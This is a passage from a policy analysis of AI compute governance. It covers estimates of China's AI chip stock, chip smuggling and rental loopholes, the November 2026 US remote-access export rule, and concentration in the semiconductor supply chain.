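The photographs don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that a chip starts work four months after its sale. They concluded that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Nvidia's GB200 rack uses about 2 kilowatts per chip, so the same 170 megawatts could power about 85,000 of its chips, equivalent to over 200,000 H100e. An analyst who knew the exact power but assumed the wrong chip could therefore be off by a factor of 2.6. Any error in the estimates of Huawei's sales also affects the result.

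Even so, the study clearly shows that Horinger has far less compute than the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its estimated range. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026, when the fourth building should start up, and 141,000 in early 2028.

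Satellites are much less useful for counting a whole country's chips, because someone has to find every site first. The chips that Zakaria estimates are in China would fill about 22 campuses like Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions broadly and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The rest of the chips may be in smaller sites, in places nobody has examined, or in storage. For this reason, Federal Reserve (2026) staff treated Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

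### Customs records and China's own figure

Customs records cover whole countries. Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through a packaging plant in Taiwan, so most leave a trade record when they are shipped abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines such records with estimates of Chinese production to estimate China's share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 10%. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18% according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News, because many of its chips are weak.

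This is consistent with ChinaTalk's count. Zakaria's estimate is 1.8 million H100e without remote access, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Including remote access raises the share to 14%. Customs records leave out chips China rents abroad and are weakest for smuggled chips.

A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cited an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, but the reader didn't specify whether those were 16-bit or 8-bit operations. If they were 16-bit, the total equals 1.6 million H100e, between Zakaria's estimates of 1.4 million for legal and domestic chips and 1.8 million with diverted chips included. If they were 8-bit, it equals only 800,000.

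### Owned, installed and used for training

Published figures differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data doesn't show who uses the chips. By King's figures, China is projected to own less than 5% as much compute as America in 2026, a gap of more than 20 to 1. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, counts all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips, and forecasts a gap of about 6 to 1 in 2027. It estimates that the gap would double to 12 to 1 if Washington shut off remote access and smuggling and withdrew licenses for the H200. This implies that those three sources would provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

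A country may also own chips that aren't running yet. Cottier and Bye assume a four-month delay between sale and use. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about a third of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past four months, and so would not be in use yet. Older chips may have failed, and ChinaTalk made no deduction for chips that had burned out, though some of China's A100s are now around six years old.

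Far fewer chips train leading models. Corvino estimates that all training in China uses 128,000 H100e, less than 5% of his total. Chips for leading models also have to be among the country's better ones, with fast links between them.

Rented chips probably belong in this count. Zakaria doubts it because sending data between China and overseas data centers takes time. But the constant traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data center, and the engineers can work from anywhere. The same reader made a similar objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's reported dependence on overseas compute also suggests that distance isn't a serious problem.

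### Could anyone enforce a cap of 10%?

Moolenaar's proposal to limit China to 10% of America's AI compute shows why these definitions matter. Yam News cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States held about 75% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be about 15 million H100e. Using ChinaTalk's medians, China could be under the limit or at nearly twice the limit:

| What counts toward China's total | H100e | Share of US total |
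|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic chips | 1.36 million | 9% |
| Those plus diverted chips | 1.82 million | 12% |
| Those plus diverted and rented chips | 2.84 million | 19% |

With ChinaTalk's uncertainty included, the last row could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. A rule or treaty could define whether rented chips count and which country they belong to, but it could not establish how many there are. With today's public evidence, an inspector could not tell a country at 9% from one at 12%.

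The date of the count matters too. If both countries' compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the figure for China is four months older than the figure for the United States, China's share will look a third too small. At the same growth rate, a fixed cap equal to 10% of the world's compute at signing would equal only 3% a year later.

Anyone who sets a cap also has to decide which chips are too weak to count toward it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that H20s did not count toward the national quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule. A country could have used up its quota of about 50,000 H100s and then bought any number of H20s, which are better than the H100 at producing tokens for a single user.

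Public estimates are good enough to show that the United States has several times as much compute as China, because that is true at both ends of ChinaTalk's range. Enforcing a precise ratio would require much better data on smuggled and rented chips. Cloud companies' billing records probably already contain the data on rented chips, and governments could require the companies to report it. Nobody keeps comparable records of smuggled chips, so a cap would need a margin of several hundred thousand H100e for those alone.

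## Who is answerable for a chip after it is designed?

Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest to count because no single company tracks a chip from design to use. Each company in the supply chain knows its own suppliers and customers, but often very little about anyone further away.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The layout and size of the die, the number of wafers, the name on the order | Who really owns the design, who gets the finished chips |
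| Packager | Which dies and memory stacks go into the chip | Who will install it |
| Designer, such as Nvidia | The chip's speed, which server makers bought it | Who uses it after the server is sold |
| Server maker | Who paid, where the servers went | Whether they stayed there |
| Data center owner | How many chips are running, who signed the lease | Whether the tenant rents them on |
| Cloud company | Who pays the bill, how many hours they used | Who ultimately owns the customer, what the work is for |

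Export law works best for trades simpler than the chip trade. A company that sells a machine tool to a factory abroad knows what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. The company can apply for a license, and officials know whom to punish if the application was false. American rules also cover later resales, but a seller's duties often depend on its "knowledge" of what will happen to the goods. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, and can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that asks reasonable questions and gets convincing lies may have no such knowledge, even if the chip ends up with a forbidden user.

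### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after the United States extended its export controls to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American technology. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a logic die that TSMC had made. Reuters reported that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

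By then Huawei had a large stockpile. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei in this way, and the highest published estimates are around 2.9 million. If Huawei lost a fifth of those 2.9 million dies in packaging and each of the rest was worth half a 910C, they would provide about 880,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. On that estimate, the dies obtained through a single false customer added more to China's supply than several years of legal H20 sales.

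TSMC had the complete layout of the die, but a layout doesn't show who commissioned it. TSMC did have some grounds for suspicion. The die was large, Sophgo was not known for chips of that size, and TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before 2020. Reuters reported in April 2025 that an American investigation could cost the company $1 billion or more, but nobody has published evidence that TSMC knew where the dies were going.

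The physical evidence is strong because TechInsights had the die in its laboratory. The account of the die's route is less certain. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American technology. The listing is an official judgment about risk, made without a trial, and Sophgo denies the account.

### A rule based on what a foundry can see

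BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on the same day as the Sophgo listing. Before the rule, a foundry could accept a designer's description of a chip unless something looked wrong. Now it has to presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14 nm process or anything more advanced is a restricted data center chip. There are three main ways to overcome that presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorized under the rule.
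- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count instead. The rule allows somewhat higher counts in later years for chips without HBM.

BIS chose to count transistors because a foundry can estimate the number itself:

transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × area of the dies in square millimeters

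TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. A die the size of those in Huawei's 910C, about 665 square millimeters, would have around 60 billion, twice the limit. TSMC could apply the limit without knowing that the design was Huawei's, because it would only need to notice that an unapproved designer had ordered a very large chip. TPP is less useful at this stage because it depends on how fast the finished chip runs, and the foundry has to rely on the designer for that information.

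The presumption also affects chips unrelated to AI. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warns that BIS could refuse the export of a chip that is too slow to be restricted if the exporter can't get reliable statements about its performance. Many processors for phones, cars and networks are made with 16 nm or more advanced processes. The burden of proving that a chip is not restricted falls mostly on small designers, because BIS already knows the large ones.

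The new checks also left a gap. Until BIS issued a clarification in May 2026, exporters were unsure whether they needed a license to supply Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware reported McGuire as saying that this uncertainty let those subsidiaries order advanced AI chips from TSMC.

According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, a single unnamed industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad before the clarification. BIS's guidance did not require data centers to switch off chips they were already running.

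### Why renting was legal

Chinese companies could use chips abroad without owning them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS repeated the advice in 2014. At the time, the advice mostly concerned ordinary business computing. A customer in another country sent in a job and received the results, while the computer stayed where it was.

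The same reasoning later applied to AI chips. Tencent needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could openly buy the same chips and rent them to Tencent without one.

Several companies can stand between a chip's designer and its user. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Nvidia sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the server maker Aivres, which sold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, and that Indosat rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. The chips never went to China. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* cites this case along with Tencent's $1.2 billion rental deal with a data center company in Japan.

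Congress began trying to change this before BIS did. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under the export control law. The same month, BIS opened a path for selling H200s to China itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described these as mixed signals about what Washington wanted. According to CFR, BIS's January policy kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centers outside China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data center in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

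### Accusations of smuggling

Renting chips abroad was legal, but shipping them on to China without a license was not. In the largest criminal case so far, American prosecutors charged several Supermicro employees in connection with $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that the employees sold servers to an intermediary that redirected them to China. A court has yet to decide whether this is true.

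Trade records show a much smaller but better documented trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. If the prosecutors are right, the Supermicro case involved nearly 190 times the value of all 50 shipments combined. Customs data may be better at revealing small dealers than employees of a large server maker, whose shipments look like normal business.

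Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware describes it as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and says it was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere, which was legal. Investigators want to know whether it also sent chips to China. Bloomberg's reporting suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The gap could mean smuggling, but the chips could also be in storage or another data center. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

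The official record so far consists of investigations. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the chronology from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records |
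| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company |
| Later | The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation |
| November 2026 | Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia |

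The joint statement promises to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

The case became a political crisis when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. BIS released its rule on remote access four days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But BIS had been working on such a rule for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that finishing it could help Commerce answer its critics. The scandal therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than the decision to write it.

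It may also have affected who wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

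### The rule of November 19, 2026

The central part of the rule is an "end-use control", which restricts an item based on how it will be used. An exporter needs a license for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP.

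Wiley reads this more narrowly than news reports, which often describe it as treating remote access as an export. BIS has not entirely abandoned its opinion that cloud computing isn't an export, and the license still applies to the chips. That may be because BIS's authority over goods is clearer than its authority over services, and the Remote Access Security Act had passed only the House.

Export controls still apply to a chip after it is delivered. Morrison Foerster explains that a data center that bought chips to serve other customers needs a license if it later starts providing more than the limit to Chinese customers. This applies even if the current holder had no part in the original export. An American chip also stays under control when a foreign company builds it into its own server, because the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with little American content does not apply.

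BIS counts linked data centers together. Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. If a cloud company has ten such sites and each provides 100 H100s to Chinese customers, the total of 15.8 million TPP exceeds the limit, even though each site alone is far below it.

| Part of the rule | Who it affects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| End-use control | Suppliers of data centers anywhere, and the data centers themselves | A license if Chinese companies get more than 12,000,000 TPP |
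| Five added countries | Anyone sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A license, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports |
| Foundries and packagers | Companies that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved or authorized | Fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted, depending on where the designer or its parent is based |
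| Recommender systems | Online shops and social media companies | No license for compute used only to recommend products or posts, but someone must report it |

The end-use control and the country requirement are separate. Oracle reportedly runs a cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia. Because Oracle is American, an exporter could send it more chips without the new country license, provided the exporter files the reports. The end-use control would still apply if ByteDance got more than 12,000,000 TPP, unless ByteDance used the chips only to choose which videos to show people, because recommenders are exempt.

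BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Governments may also have to answer for evasion in their territory. Stan reports that countries that tolerate it could face import restrictions or further license requirements.

The deadlines depend on what a company was doing when the rule took effect. The deadline for qualifying shipments that were already on their way is December 21, 2026. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it became law.

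### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can provide up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without this license before passing the limit of 12,000,000. The number is the same for the H200. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so the limit is about 300 chips, or little more than four racks. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be nearly eight times that.

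This limit is small by the standards of AI training. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 total 32 million TPP, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times the compute the limit allows. BIS clearly meant to cover more than the largest training clusters.

TPP still leaves out memory, with the result that equally rated groups of chips can differ a great deal:

| Chip | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP | H100e on 8-bit work | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
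|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 757 | 757 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 757 | 757 | 3,600 |
| AMD MI325X | 573 | 757 | 3,400 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 300 | 758 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | 222 | 505 | 1,800 |

The group of H200s can read twice as much data from memory per second as the group of B300s, although both have almost exactly the same TPP. That is a large difference for inference, where the chips spend much of their time reading from memory. The B300s also look weaker than the others on 8-bit work because their TPP comes from their 4-bit speed.

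BIS had dealt with this problem ten months earlier in its policy on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), which limits both TPP and memory bandwidth. The November rule uses only TPP for the data center limit. If the rule is meant to restrict training, as its text suggests, using TPP alone is a reasonable simplification, because training depends more on arithmetic. TPP is a poorer measure of how many people a Chinese company can serve with a finished model.

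TPP is also a measure of speed, so it doesn't reflect how long the chips are used. Under the limit as written, a university spin-off in Shanghai that rents 1,000 H100s for one day is getting significant compute.

### The government's case and industry's objections

The government's main argument is that the rules should be consistent. BIS says it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It made little sense to require a license when Tencent bought a chip in Malaysia but not when it rented the same chip from another company there. According to the rule's text, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the restrictions will also make it harder for such companies to train advanced models on American chips.

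The owner of a rented chip, however, can disconnect the customer, while the US government can't reach a chip sold to China. Someone worried mainly about losing control of hardware might therefore prefer renting to the H200 sales that BIS allowed in January. But that advantage matters only if someone is ready to disconnect a customer. A model the customer has already trained can't be taken back, so the government has the better argument on training.

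Industry's objections are mostly about cost and uncertainty. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers, so it may be hard to tell when several sites become a "unified whole". The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable". Companies that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice now have to worry that the government considers their old arrangements illegal.

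BIS used a procedure that let it skip consultation before the rule took effect. The disruption began almost at once. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that research firm's work, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or canceled. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. The rule requires a license for those shipments rather than banning them, but a bank has little reason to finance a data center whose chips might not arrive.

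Local companies in the five countries also have a grievance, because a Malaysian cloud company, for example, needs a license for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. Singapore's government has been more cautious than hostile. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two ministries are consulting the affected companies and said they do not condone using Singapore to evade other countries' laws. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened to respond but did not say how.

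### Can BIS enforce it?

The rule requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters all to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This improves on a system in which each company could hold the next one responsible. But if they all rely on the customer's own paperwork, they could all accept the same false answer. Megaspeed, whose ownership C4ADS describes as opaque, dealt with Nvidia for years.

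BIS also has limited power over chips that are already abroad. Under the rule, a data center that keeps serving Chinese companies without a license after February 17 would "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, as most cloud companies do, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

Shipping records cannot be used to determine whether the exemption for recommender systems applies, because a chip can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. To find out how a chip is being used, someone has to inspect its workload or trust the customer's report. McGuire's complaint that Commerce has few ways to prove the January rule's certifications false applies here too.

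Enforcement also depends on politics. Commerce was investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later the Treasury secretary was still complaining that the department had acted too slowly. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A company deciding how carefully to check its customers will notice how quickly the government acts.

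### What Chinese labs may do

The rule is likely to affect Chinese labs even if BIS enforces it unevenly, because their suppliers don't want to lose access to Nvidia's chips. Rented chips make up over a third of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, and Moonshot reportedly expects much longer gaps between its models without them. Some of that supply will remain, since recommenders are exempt and BIS can grant licenses.

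SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models inside China and run them abroad. Training, the hardest work, would then depend on the scarcest chips. The labs would compete with every other Chinese company that wants Huawei's best chips or the Nvidia chips already in the country.

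## Does a concentrated industry make AI easier to govern?

Any data center in the world might rent chips to a Chinese lab, so BIS's remote-access rule puts duties on many companies. But very few companies make the chips. Belfield finds that many steps in chip production have fewer suppliers than any of the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade, and concludes that international rules for advanced AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Governments could also encourage countries to accept inspections by selling chips only to those that do.

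### The argument for keeping the supply chain narrow

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) goes further and urges governments to keep the industry concentrated. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, though he doesn't call for an immediate halt.

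Under Barnett's plan, governments would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, move every large cluster into data centers that inspectors can monitor, and make sure new chips go only to those data centers. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories make them, which is why he calls concentration a "governance asset". He recommends export controls to keep chipmaking equipment from spreading, at least to countries that seem unlikely to accept inspections. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so he doesn't expect a surprise competitor soon.

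The industry's rapid growth supports his argument. Suppose the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and inspectors begin recording every new chip as it leaves the factory. After one year, they would have covered 70% (1 − 1/3.3) of all the compute ever sold, and after two years 91%, even if they never found any of the older chips.

However, tracking a high share of the world's compute may not be enough. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. One percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, so inspectors could track 99% of the total and still miss enough for such a run.

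Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would therefore take 1,000 in about four years at the slowest rate, or in less than 14 months at the fastest. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a few chips are enough to run it. Concentration in chipmaking therefore helps governments mainly with the largest training runs, and only for a limited time.

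### How concentrated is each step?

Economists often measure concentration by the effective number of firms:

effective number of firms = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of the firms' market shares)

Four equal firms give a result of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the market and the others have 1% each, the result is about 1.06.

| Step | Largest firms | Combined share | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
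| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 1 |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% | 2.6 |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | Over 60% of compute | At most 2.8 |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Over 85% | At most 4.2 |
| Owning AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of compute | At most 8.7 |

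The last three results are upper limits because the individual shares are only partly known. Even so, the results show that lithography and manufacturing are close to monopolies, while ownership is much more spread out.

Estimates of Nvidia's share vary. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power, close to Epoch AI's figure. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) gives about 80% of the market for high-end data center chips, and *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (夏, 2026) gives about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. The estimates probably differ because Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which never reach a market. Suppose Nvidia supplies 60% of all compute, in-house chips supply 30% and other sellers supply 10%. Nvidia then supplies 60 ÷ 70, or 86%, of the compute from chips that anyone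 can buy.

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated as the hyperscalers' share rises. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI estimates that its own TPUs make up nearly 4 million of that.

### CUDA and the chips that bypass Nvidia

Software protects Nvidia's position as much as hardware does. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007, is a set of programming tools and ready-made routines for its chips. Developers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework calls routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each chip, such as one for multiplying two matrices. Teams that want more speed write their own routines in CUDA, and these normally run only on Nvidia's hardware. To switch to another supplier, a team has to rewrite them, find the new bugs and check that the model still works as well as before.

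The cost of switching chip suppliers matters much more to small customers. Suppose a rival's chips do the same work for 10% less, and switching takes $20 million of engineers' time. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips would need 20 years to recover that cost, while one that spends $10 billion a year would need about a week.

Nvidia's largest customers are developing or buying alternatives to its chips. 夏 reports that Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to other companies, that OpenAI is developing one called Jalapeno with Broadcom, and that Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from other suppliers. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 chip designs. Nvidia's 75% profit margin, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's, gives them a strong incentive.

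Nvidia is still far ahead in sales. Its data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026), while AMD's was $6.7 billion in its latest quarter. Amazon's chip business has passed $20 billion a year, according to the broker GO Markets, but that includes ordinary processors and networking chips. Researchers still rely especially heavily on Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of the chip mentions it tracks in AI papers this year. The largest developers rarely disclose their hardware in papers, so that figure mostly describes universities and smaller companies.

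Custom chips make chip design less concentrated, but they hardly change manufacturing. TSMC still makes Google's and Amazon's chips, which use memory from the same three companies. An inspector at TSMC's factories would see all of these chips, while a government that relied on Nvidia to screen customers or build in safeguards would miss more than a third of new compute. Google has so far kept nearly all its TPUs in its own data centers, where smugglers can't easily reach them. Selling TPUs to outside companies will remove some of that protection.

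### The chokepoints belong to several countries

Making an advanced chip requires a Dutch lithography machine, a Taiwanese factory and, in most cases, South Korean memory. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each block a policy by refusing to cooperate. The United States can put pressure on them by claiming authority over goods made with American technology, but it needs their officials to enforce the rules and their companies to keep investing.

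US allies' interests differ from Washington's. South Korean companies earn more than 80% of HBM revenue, and the controls on HBM cost them sales in China. Yet South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation as of June 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute, so it gets most of the benefit of the controls while its allies bear part of the cost.

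American policy has also been hard to follow. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that President Trump scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. The think tank considers this especially disruptive for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Chipmakers there have to plan factories years ahead, and American rules have sometimes changed within months.

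Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a coalition of democracies that would build data centers and secure the supply chain together. They suggest that countries hosting AI data centers could gain the kind of influence that OPEC's members have over oil, because even a single-digit percentage of world supply would matter if a government could credibly take it offline.

The comparison with OPEC is weaker than it looks, because oil left in the ground can be sold later, while an idle chip loses value as better ones arrive. By the paper's own estimate, a new 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month, so carrying out a threat to switch it off would be expensive. The chips would also often belong to an American company, which could send its next order elsewhere. ASML and TSMC give their governments a stronger position because their customers have no alternative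 supplier.

### When the government takes a share of the sales

A dominant supplier has its own interests and the means to promote them. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain from it. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman report that Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump in person against the H20 restrictions in 2025, and that by July Nvidia said it would get licenses to resume sales.

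In exchange for the licenses, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the reopened China sales. For the H200, Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026), which draws on the transcript of Huang's interview with House committees. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the government planned to collect its share by having the chips pass through the United States, where officials could charge a 25% tariff.

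Nvidia could afford to pay because it has so little competition. At a price of $27,000 and a 75% margin, an H200 costs about $6,750 to make. A 25% charge takes another $6,750 and leaves Nvidia with $13,500. Even at Trump's opening figure of 50%, Nvidia would have kept $6,750 per chip. (The 75% is a general figure for Nvidia's high-end chips, and the margin on the H200 may be different.)

The Commerce Department licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese buyers, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). At $27,000 each, the government's share would have been about $3.9 billion. That is a small sum for the US Treasury, but the government still gives up revenue whenever BIS refuses a license for security reasons. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House China committee, objected to the H20 deal on these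 grounds: "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue."

If the president and one chief executive can settle the terms of a security control in a private negotiation, allied governments have less reason to accept losses for it. That is true even if, as a defender could argue, the charge works like any tariff, making Nvidia's chips more expensive in China and leaving the security review in place. The arrangement was also fragile. Nvidia stopped selling the H200 in China within a week of Huang's resignation, although new American rules came out in the same week and may have contributed.

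### China has chokepoints too

China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components. It restricted exports of some of them in April 2025 and greatly expanded the controls in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October controls covered foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the expansion as part of a deal between President Xi and President Trump.

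On November 9, 2026, Beijing extended that suspension by only two months. Later that month, after BIS had published the remote-access rule, Beijing also extended a suspension of curbs on exporting critical minerals to the United States, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. Both suspensions run out in January. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17 to get American licenses, so Beijing can decide whether to extend the suspensions again before that part of the rule takes full effect.

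The dispute over Nexperia involved much simpler products, cheap chips for cars and appliances. Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over the company's major decisions, fearing that technology and production would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers warned they would have to stop production lines, and Honda cut output in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

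A component that costs a few cents can therefore stop a car factory if nobody else can supply it in time. Neither a count of advanced chips nor a list of companies with valuable technology would cover Nexperia's products. The dispute also involved packaging, the same kind of step that limited AI chip production in 2023 and 2025.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

A government that uses a chokepoint gives its rivals a reason to develop alternatives. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had dropped to 50%. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek, which once failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Koh reports that DeepSeek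 will also help Huawei develop programming tools.

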